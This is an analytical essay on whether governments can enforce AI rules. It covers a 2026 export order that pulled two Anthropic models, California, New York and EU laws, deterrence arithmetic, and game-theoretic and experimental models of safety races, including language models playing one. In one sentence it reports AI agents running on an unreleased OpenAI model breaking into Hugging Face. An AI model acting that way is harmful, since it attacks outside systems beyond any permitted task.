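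OpenAI released GPT 5.6 to the public on 9 July, after more government testing. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes a White House official who denied that the government had approved the release: "No such permission is required or granted." Trump's executive order of 2 June had ruled out compulsory licensing, so OpenAI could formally have refused to comply.

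But OpenAI had just seen the government force a rival's best models off the market. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau that enforces export controls, told a House committee that companies now knew there were "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route (S&P Global, 2026). The June order probably made OpenAI more willing to agree, though OpenAI said a short delay was the best path to a broad release.

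### Whether the order was arbitrary

Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department had the power it used. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, its export bureau had said that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that someone using Fable 5 receives only answers, never the model's parameters or code. The government could reply that a foreign company can use those answers to train a model that imitates Fable 5. But the export rule on sharing software with foreigners inside the country already exempts ordinary software in its finished, machine-readable form, even though engineers can work backwards from it to the original code. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23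 June to have the order set aside.

Others objected to the lack of a published standard. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick what criteria he had used and whether unrestricted models had the same capability. Anthropic said they did. Amazon's report contained one demonstration of how to exploit a weakness, and every model Anthropic tested, including much less capable ones, could reproduce it. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to.

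Some critics suspected that the administration was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms that would have let the military use them for any lawful purpose. The administration reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills.

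These are good reasons to want a statute with clear criteria and a right of appeal, and Anthropic has asked for such a law. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for new models in August but did not publish it. However, the objections don't support the claim that governments cannot stop AI companies. Anthropic obeyed an order without waiting for a court to rule, even though it considered the order mistaken and specialists considered the legal theory behind it weak.

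### Deployment stopped, but development continued

Deploying a model means letting people use it, while developing one means doing the research and training that produce it. Lutnick's letter restricted who could access two finished models but did not require Anthropic to stop training new ones.

The order could still have slowed research indirectly. Anthropic's foreign employees could not lawfully use Mythos 5 without a licence until 26 June, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that that day's letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. Some engineers had to work on the new classifier. Rozenshtein warned that losing access might hamper the researchers needed to fix the problem. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, speculated that people worried about AI's dangers might welcome the order because it could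 slow development.

There seems to be no public measure of any such slowdown. Anthropic introduced another model, Claude Sonnet 5, at about the time the controls ended, but it must have done most of the training earlier. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that by August Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development, up from effectively nothing at the start of the year. That figure measures Claude's share of the work and is only weak evidence of how fast the work goes. Research plainly continued, but a delay of a week or two could easily go unnoticed in data this coarse.

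Anthropic could easily afford to go on training despite any income it lost because of the order. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter. That implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion, or $2.3 billion for every 18 days. The order put only part of that at risk, because customers could still use Anthropic's other models. The company also had $112 billion in cash at the end of June.

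Stopping deployment helps with some dangers more than others. Keeping a model from customers directly reduces the risk that criminals will use it to break into computers, but it helps much less if the danger comes from models inside the laboratory. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on a model OpenAI had not released, so a ban on releasing it would have made no difference. OpenAI paused some training after that incident, but that was its own decision.

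### Whether competitors gained

Some customers moved quickly. OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers switch among hundreds of models, publishes how much text each model processes. *Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days* (2026) uses these figures to compare AI developers' shares of the text users sent in June.

| Week | Anthropic | Z.ai (China) | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June, before Fable 5 | 19.1% | 0% | 3.4% |
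| 9–15 June, release and shutdown | 20.7% | 0% | 2.9% |
| 16–22 June | 17.7% | 4.7% | 4.3% |
| 23–29 June | 17.6% | 6.7% | 4.5% |

The analysis's conclusion that Z.ai took most of what Anthropic lost is too strong. Z.ai released a new model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, and it would have won customers in any case. The daily figures in the same analysis also imply that Z.ai started with a share of nearly 2% rather than zero. Anthropic's loss looks large partly because it is measured from the week Fable 5 came out. Compared with the week before that, Anthropic's share fell by only 1.5 percentage points, and the amount of text it handled rose by about a fifth because OpenRouter as a whole was growing.

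KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reports that use of Chinese models on OpenRouter more than doubled between the end of May and the end of June. Price contributed to the increase as well as the shutdown. The article describes American companies switching to save money, and Chinese models had overtaken American ones on OpenRouter several times since February. OpenRouter's users are mostly engineers who can change models easily, so they probably reacted faster than large companies with long contracts.

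Investors expected Z.ai to benefit from the order. Its shares rose more than 30% on the Monday after the order (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*), though it had released GLM-5.2 at about the same time. Anthropic's prospectus lists the June order among government actions that could harm its business if repeated (Business Standard, 2026, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*). Anthropic's growth did slow in the third quarter, but thezvi attributes this mainly to disappointing models and strong competition from OpenAI.

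So the replacement claim has some support as a claim about customers, but much less as a claim about capability. GLM-5.2 was ready before the order could have influenced its training, and the models people switched to were mostly weaker than the one they had lost. A longer suspension would have given competitors more time, and perhaps more money, to catch up.

### The standing laws

The June order lasted less than three weeks and applied to one company. Laws that apply to every large developer for years are a better test of whether companies leave or disobey, although existing laws of this kind require much less than the order did.

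| Law | Main duties for the largest developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Safety plan, outside audits, ability to shut a model down, no release if the risk of catastrophe is unreasonable | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
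| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Document models, summarise training data, respect copyright, and for the most capable models test for and reduce serious risks | Duties began in August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

California's SB 1047 would have been the hardest test of the argument. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote in August 2024 that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it applied to any company doing business in the state, so a company could not avoid it by moving its head office. Anthropic judged that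 the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Kwon's prediction went untested because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. His main objection was that it targeted models by size and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later, kept the disclosure duties and dropped the power to prevent a release. Opponents now talked less about companies leaving California and more about conflicting state rules. Anthropic endorsed the law, but the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that it could squeeze out start-ups and entrench the largest companies.

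OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are still based in California and still sell or release models there. They and xAI have published safety frameworks. But all five had already published something similar after promising to do so at a 2024 international summit in Seoul, so the law did little to bring the frameworks about. It probably does more to make the companies keep them up to date and follow them. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied it. Without a published framework, the group would have had little to check the company against.

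Companies that dislike a law can also challenge it in court instead of ignoring it. xAI did this when it sued California over a separate law on disclosing training data, and a court might agree with the company.

**The RAISE Act** prompted a more specific prediction, that developers would withhold their best models from New York. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that the act's duties were too light to give developers an economic reason to do that. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul secured changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. The changes removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers have not withdrawn from New York, but the law does not yet bind them, so this is only evidence that the prospect of the law has not driven them away.

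Both state laws have also faced federal attempts to override them. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure 99 to 1. Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025 (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). The order told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, since a president cannot repeal them himself. States have kept legislating. Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart's *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026).

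### The EU AI Act

The best-known threat to leave came in May 2023, when Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply with the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave. In June more than 150 executives signed an open letter warning that the draft would hurt Europe's competitiveness and push innovative companies abroad.

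OpenAI stayed in the EU. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code that companies could use to show that they were obeying the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and France's Mistral signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta still has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

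The prediction that companies would withhold products was more accurate. In 2024 Meta withheld models that handle both images and text from the EU, and its 2025 licence for Llama 4 denied European companies the right to use such models directly. Google's Bard chatbot reached the EU months after its American launch. Data protection law seems to have been a bigger cause than the AI Act, whose duties for these models had not yet taken effect. Even so, regulation delayed some products for European users and kept others from them entirely, and anyone defending the Act should count that as a drawback.

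Opponents have also won delays. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months. The proposal left the duties for general-purpose models on their original timetable.

Two Italian cases show how much the effect of a government's order depends on the company receiving it. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority told OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and age checks. In January 2025 the same authority acted against DeepSeek, which replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone could still download its open-weight models.

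### From light duties to a ban

These cases are decent evidence that large developers with offices, customers and investors in a jurisdiction will usually obey its rules, but they are a poor guide to how developers would respond to a ban on training more capable models, mainly because a ban would cost them much more. A safety framework takes some staff time. The June order cost Anthropic part of its revenue for 18 days, and the company could reasonably hope to get its models back soon. A long ban on training would threaten a developer's business and give it far more reason to sue, lobby, move abroad or cheat, even if the legal penalties were heavier.

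Violations of an order to stop training would also be harder to see. Any customer could check within minutes whether Fable 5 was still running, because Anthropic kept the model on servers it controlled, but training happens out of the public's sight.

The laws that took effect are not a fair sample either. Newsom vetoed the most demanding bill, and New York softened another before it became law. Altman's threat concerned a draft that European legislators later changed. If the strictest proposals fail or are weakened whenever companies object, the remaining laws will be ones that companies can accept, and few companies will have left, whether or not a stricter law would have driven them out.

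Governments may also be able to do more than this evidence suggests. Anthropic gave up its best models under a hurried order whose legal authority was doubtful. A clear statute that also bound its competitors would be harder to challenge, and obeying it would put the company at less of a disadvantage. A closer test of whether governments can stop AI development would be an order to halt a training run already under way at a company that wanted to finish it.

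## Working out why an actor would break the rule

A company ordered to stop a training run would compare what it could gain by carrying on with what it might lose. The same company may obey one rule and break another, but people who say that bad actors will ignore any law treat rule-breakers as a fixed group. A company's choice depends on how much it would lose by obeying, how likely the authorities are to notice a violation, what they can do about it, and how its rivals behave.

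### When breaking a rule pays

The standard account of this choice is *Crime and Punishment*, a paper that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968 and reprinted in 1974. FindLaw summarises his condition: a person commits an offence if its expected utility is positive, meaning that the good and bad outcomes, each weighted by its probability, add up to a net gain. For a company that cares only about its average profit, this becomes:

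breaking the rule pays if gain > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a developer would gain $500 million by skipping a required test, and the regulator has a 25% chance of finding out. For the expected penalty to outweigh the gain, the penalty must exceed $500 million ÷ 0.25, or $2 billion. It would have to exceed $1 billion if the chance of detection were 50%, and $10 billion if it were 5%.

A gain of that size is plausible. Anthropic's revenue averaged $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. If a new model raised revenue by a tenth, releasing it a month early would bring in about $560 million in extra sales, though less in profit.

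The maximum fines in the main AI laws differ enormously. The last column applies Becker's condition with a 25% chance of detection.

| Law | Maximum fine | Largest gain the fine would deter |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $250,000 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $250,000, then $750,000 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more | About $500 million for a company with a turnover of $67 billion |

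Anthropic's turnover would be $67 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. The European cap is based on the previous year's turnover, so it lags behind when a company is growing fast.

The American fines could not deter a gain of $500 million even if detection were certain, unless prosecutors could prove hundreds of violations. But the duties in those laws mostly take staff time, so a company gains little by disobeying, and anyone can check whether it has published its safety framework. A small fine may therefore be enough. If the same $1 million fine were the only penalty for breaking a ban on training, a frontier developer could treat it as a minor expense.

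Legislators could set much higher fines. Polinsky and Shavell (1984), in *Optimal use of fines and imprisonment*, credit Becker with showing that the best fine for someone indifferent to risk equals everything the person owns, because a large fine costs society little to impose and lets the authorities spend less on detection. Few legislatures go that far, partly because courts make mistakes. Criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity, which is a reason to pay for inspections before raising fines.

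A company that breaks a rule risks more than a fine. A licensing authority can refuse its next licence, and the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 put far more of Anthropic's income at risk than any single fine under SB 53 could. People harmed by a model can sue for damages. Investors may sell their shares or replace the managers, and a cloud company can cut off a customer's access to chips. The threat of prison matters because a manager cannot pass the sentence on to shareholders. American export law allows up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations, a penalty that chip smugglers also face.

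The chance of detection depends in turn on whether the regulator has a reason to look. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, modelled users, developers and regulators together. A developer in their model gains by complying only if:

penalty × share of regulators that enforce × share of users who adopt AI > extra cost of safety

If every user adopts AI, if a quarter of regulators enforce the rules, and if safety costs $500 million, the penalty must again exceed $2 billion. But in the basic model, enforcement costs regulators money and brings them nothing, so they always do better by not enforcing the rules, and no penalty on developers can change that. Alalawi and colleagues found two remedies. Governments can reward regulators that catch unsafe developers, which works if AI isn't too risky for users. Users can also refuse AI systems overseen by regulators with a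 bad record, which works if enforcement is cheap enough.

### Races between developers

A company that skips safety tests may overtake rivals that run them, so the gain from breaking a rule depends on the competition. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of this. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster.

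Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 nobody minds who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so it gains εse/μ. But it also runs an extra risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the cost are equal:

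s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them increases, and rises with μ, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1:

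| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More knowledge increases the danger here because a team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety. With five teams that know nothing about their own or each other's capability, halving the enmity between them reduces the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. Adding teams nearly always increases the danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then cut safety, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

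The later paper *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies the result about knowledge. It finds that when capabilities are revealed, developers that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close may race to the bottom on safety. A law that makes companies publish their models' capabilities could therefore help or harm, depending on how close the leaders are. Publishing safety procedures is different because it reveals less to rivals about who is ahead.

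The model supports policies that reduce the number of competing teams, such as mergers and joint projects. It leaves out the drawbacks of concentration, including the cartel that critics of Amodei's plan fear.

### When sanctions help and when they go too far

Speed can be worth some risk, so a rule against every shortcut may do harm. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds to find out when the risk is worth taking. A safe developer pays a cost in each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed, s, but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its winnings. The developers share a small benefit in every round, and the first to finish takes a large prize. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing better, so the model shows which behaviour spreads.

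When the prize is much larger than the benefits along the way, two thresholds decide the outcome.

- All the developers do better if everyone is safe when p > 1 − 1/s. If everyone is unsafe, they finish s times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p, so unsafe development is worse once s × (1 − p) falls below 1.
- Safe behaviour spreads without any rule only when p > 1 − 1/(3s).

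If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds for the risk of a setback are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, the risk is enough to deter unsafe development. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe development takes over although everyone would be better off without it, so sanctions can help. Below 33%, developers gain more from speed than they lose from setbacks, so sanctions make them worse off, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation.

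These thresholds count only benefits and losses to the developers. They stay the same if a setback hurts all the developers, but if it also hurts the public, a rule may be worth having below 33%. In a long race with a distant prize, the benefits of each round matter more, and safe developers often do well without help.

Han, Pereira and colleagues then modelled sanctions in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), where safe developers can slow down unsafe ones but lose some speed themselves. If a sanction completely stops an unsafe developer, safe behaviour prevails throughout the middle range, even when the sanction also stops the developer that imposes it. Sanctions can also suppress useful risk-taking where the danger is low. In several scenarios, rewarding safe developers with extra speed avoided that problem.

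A regulator would have to know p and s to aim its sanctions well, and nobody knows either for frontier AI. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, looked for a rule that works without them. Before the race, each developer can offer to make a binding promise to act safely, which takes effect only if the other agrees. A developer that promises and then cheats faces a sanction from its partner or an outside institution, while one that refuses to promise can take risks without being sanctioned. Refusing brings little advantage, because developers willing to promise also take risks when they race against one that refuses.

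In the short race the paper studies, this arrangement produced good outcomes for the developers at every level of risk, and more safety than punishment alone at middle levels of risk. The arrangement depends on sanctions, and the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 has no penalties, so these results give no reason to expect companies to keep it. The right to refuse is also harder to defend when a refusing company's failure could harm the public.

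### Experiments with people and language models

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of this race for money. They recruited participants online, paired them up and asked each to run a company. In every round both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. The choices also earned small payments:

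| Own choice | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

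The 340 people who completed the task chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. The researchers had wrongly predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%. A separate test of willingness to gamble did not predict who chose Unsafe.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. In one analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance in the analysis that the researchers had registered in advance, which allows for differences between pairs. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this was significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The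 pattern tended to reverse after a player's own Unsafe move.

Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, and warn that the patterns may not be causal. People playing for a few pounds are also a poor model of a company with lawyers and a board. Still, the results give reason to doubt that raising a penalty will always change behaviour, and suggest that seeing rivals comply may matter as much.

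In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues repeated the two-player race with seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. People had played it 56% of the time over the same rounds. The three Gemini models played Unsafe most often, at 73% to 83%. The researchers also found 11 common patterns in the players' moves, which covered about 87% of the human and model records. People had used all 11, while every record from Claude Opus 5 fitted one of two. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's records fitted none of the patterns.

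A model can choose a legal move without understanding the game, so Pham and colleagues tested how well a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood it. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoffs only 17% of the time. They did not give the other seven models this test, so some of the differences between models may reflect confusion or wording rather than strategy. The study is therefore weak evidence about what drives AI companies, though it would matter more if companies let AI agents make decisions about safety.

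### A weak safety rule can lower safety

A badly placed rule can reduce safety even when every company obeys it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this with a model of two companies. The first builds a general-purpose AI model with some level of safety. The second adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening, and can add more safety. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

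In their simplest example, revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and each company's cost is exactly the square of what it adds. If they split the revenue equally, the model gives these results:

| Minimum safety required | Safety added by the first company | Final safety | First company's profit | Second company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.38 for the finished product only | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
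| 0.50 for the general model and 1.00 for the product | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The second row shows the rule backfiring. Without a rule, the first company pays for some safety because the second won't add enough by itself. If the law requires the second company to reach 0.38, the first can spend nothing on safety and still receive half the revenue from a product that safe. The first company then does very slightly better than it would without the rule, the second does much worse, and the product is about a quarter less safe.

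In the third row, both companies earn more than they did without regulation. Each had been spending too little on safety because it paid the full cost but received only half the extra revenue. They could promise each other to spend more, but the second company would gain by breaking its promise after the first had paid. The law makes both promises reliable. Laufer and colleagues prove that, as long as each company gets a share of the revenue, some weak rule on the second company alone will backfire. They also prove that some pair of higher minimums will benefit both.

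The result depends on customers paying for safety, and on penalties strict enough that everyone complies. If safety brought in no revenue, the first company would have no reason to add any, and regulating the second could hardly make things worse. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about proposals like IBM's, which would regulate uses of AI but not the technology itself. It also shows that companies may want a law for honest commercial reasons, which Trump doubted when he asked who had ever sought regulation of their own industry.

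### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

In an assurance game, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, each company prefers to hold back as long as it expects the others to hold back too. A rule with fairly small penalties may therefore work in an assurance game even if it would fail in a prisoner's dilemma.

The payoffs in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han show how danger can turn one game into the other. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the average length, and each player is either always Safe or always Unsafe. A player can expect to earn:

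| Maximum risk of a setback | Both Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 5 | 49 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 5 | 12 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, Unsafe gives a player a higher payoff whatever the rival does, and both players do slightly better if both choose it than if both choose Safe. Between about 13% and 51%, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. At 60% and 90%, they form an assurance game, because Safe is the best reply to a Safe rival. To choose Safe, a player must be at least 68% confident that the rival will too when the maximum risk is 60%, but only 3% confident when it is 90%. Convincing developers that a technology is dangerous can thus have some of the same effect as a penalty.

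People nevertheless played Unsafe as often at 90% as at 60%, possibly because they could cheat a little. Against a rival who is always Safe, a single Unsafe move in nine rounds wins the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, even when the maximum risk is 90%. That is worth about 99 on average, compared with 59 for staying Safe. A pact that companies would never openly abandon can fail in the same way if each skips a few tests, so inspectors have to look for small violations as well as large ones.

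A smaller penalty can also deter a company if it trusts its rivals to obey. Suppose breaking a rule would gain a company $500 million if its rivals obey, but $1.5 billion if they don't, because obeying alone would lose it many customers. With a 25% chance of detection, a $3 billion penalty costs a violator $750 million on average. That deters the company only if it thinks its rivals are at least 75% likely to obey. If it expects them all to break the rule, the penalty must exceed $6 billion. Showing companies that their competitors are complying can therefore deter violations as much as doubling the penalty would.

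Which game applies depends on what the actor would do if it were certain that its rivals had stopped. If it would carry on, the penalty has to outweigh the whole gain from getting ahead. If it would stop, inspections that prove the others have stopped may be enough. A company's statements are weak evidence, since a company that intends to cheat also wants its rivals to slow down. Its conduct is better evidence, especially whether it slows down when ahead, accepts inspectors before its rivals do, and supports penalties that would apply to itself.

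A shared danger does not guarantee an assurance game. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that developers may race however large the catastrophe, because coming second would be so bad for them that waiting loses its value. A company that expects a rival to release a dangerous system anyway may think its own restraint would do little to prevent the disaster. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the usual assumption that competition to build AI with general human-level abilities is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that the benefits of winning may be smaller than people think, and that racing increases the danger and the chance that opponents will race. Much of this disagreement is about how dangerous the technology is and how much one developer's restraint affects the others.

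The leading American developers show some signs of being in an assurance game. Anthropic accepted outside evaluators before its rivals did, and OpenAI voluntarily paused a training run for a short time. But no developer has yet given up a lead for long. Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins fits a prisoner's dilemma better, because it is a reason to keep racing even if China stopped. No court can fine rival states, so a penalty that works on companies may have no equivalent between governments.

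## Estimating what a law achieves when some ignore it

Even with heavy penalties, some companies will gain by breaking the law, or think they will. People evade tax in every country that has taxes, yet hardly anyone concludes that tax law is worthless. Whether a few violations make a law on AI ineffective depends on how the total harm changes with the number of violators, which varies from one danger to another.

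### Three patterns of harm

Public goods benefit everyone, whether or not they helped to provide them. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) distinguished three ways that people's contributions to such goods can combine. Economists had usually assumed the first, in which contributions add up. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines the result, as when each family on a low island builds one stretch of the sea wall and the lowest stretch determines whether everyone floods. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for the same cure. Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, sorts global public goods in a similar way and adds a category for mutual restraint, where states agree on what not to do. Laws against dangerous AI belong in that category, and the harm they address can follow any of the three patterns.

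Some harms add up across actors. If nine of ten equal polluters stop and the tenth continues as before, pollution falls by 90 percent. Fraud with cloned voices and bias in hiring software work roughly the same way. For these harms, a law that most companies obey prevents most of the harm, because each violation adds only its own share.

Other harms need only one actor, such as a developer that loses control of a dangerous system. How much partial compliance helps then depends on how the harm arises. If each developer runs its own risk of an accident, every developer that becomes safer makes a disaster less likely. But criminals looking for help with an attack will choose the model with the weakest safeguards, so guarding eight models does little good if two equally capable ones are unguarded. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), which is about networks of AI agents, argues that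 where security depends on the weakest link, compliance by the major actors is not enough, so regulators can't rely on the usual strategy of concentrating on the most important firms.

Hirshleifer was more hopeful about weakest-link cases, where the smallest contribution sets everyone's protection. He showed that people fall less far short of the ideal contribution in these cases than when contributions add up, because anyone who shirks lowers everyone's protection, including their own. That may apply to developers that fear an accident, but not to someone who sells unguarded models to criminals and expects others to suffer the consequences.

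In the third pattern, harm becomes certain once anyone passes some point. Publishing an easy recipe for a deadly virus might be such a point, and some people think building the first superintelligence would be another. The outcome depends only on the most advanced actor, as in Hirshleifer's best-shot rule, except that the result is a disaster instead of a cure. If some capable actor ignores the law or is beyond its reach, the law can only delay the disaster.

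### An invented example with ten developers

In this invented example, ten developers each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, independently of one another. The chance that none does is 0.98^10, or 81.7%, so the chance of at least one disaster is 18.3%.

A new law then requires precautions that cut a developer's risk to 0.5%. Eight developers obey the law and two ignore it. The chance of a disaster becomes 1 − 0.995^8 × 0.98^2, or 7.7%. The law has removed more than half the danger even though a fifth of the developers break it.

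If the two rule-breakers also become twice as dangerous, perhaps because they hire reckless engineers who left the other eight, the total risk is 11.5%, still well below 18.3%. The law increases the total risk only if the risk from each rule-breaker exceeds about 7.8% a year, nearly four times what it was before.

The result is much more sensitive to the number of rule-breakers:

| Developers that ignore the law | Yearly risk if they stay at 2% each | Yearly risk if they rise to 4% each | Risk from each above which the law does harm |
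|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% | 8.2% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 11.8% | 20.5% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 15.8% | 28.6% | 2.4% |

If half the developers ignore the law and become twice as dangerous as a result, the law makes matters slightly worse. A legislature that expects such poor compliance should improve enforcement first, or choose a rule that is easier to obey.

The example assumes that all ten developers start with the same risk, which favors the law. The developers most likely to ignore a safety law may already be the most dangerous. Suppose the two rule-breakers carry a risk of 6% each and the other eight only 1% each, which gives about the same total as before, 18.5%. If the law again cuts the risk from the eight by three-quarters, the total falls only to 13.4%, so the law still helps, but about half as much as in the first example.

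Rule-breakers also do not necessarily become more dangerous when others obey. They may copy safety methods that the others publish, or feel less pressure to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this pressure with three developers that compete for a commercial prize and all lose everything if any of them causes a catastrophe. The model covers the period in which AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. When the developers race, each spends half its compute on making AI more capable, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan took the last two figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as illustrations. AI researchers gave much lower risks in surveys, with medians of 5% to 10%.

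If one developer in the model almost stops its capability research, the other two cut the share of their compute they devote to it from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If all three follow the same rule, it falls to 6%. One developer's restraint therefore achieves 27% of the reduction that the common rule does. If one developer holds back by less, its rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with what a company would be worth without it, and speed up if the prize is small. Whether obedience by some makes the rest more reckless therefore depends on the market, and anyone who claims that it will should say by how much.

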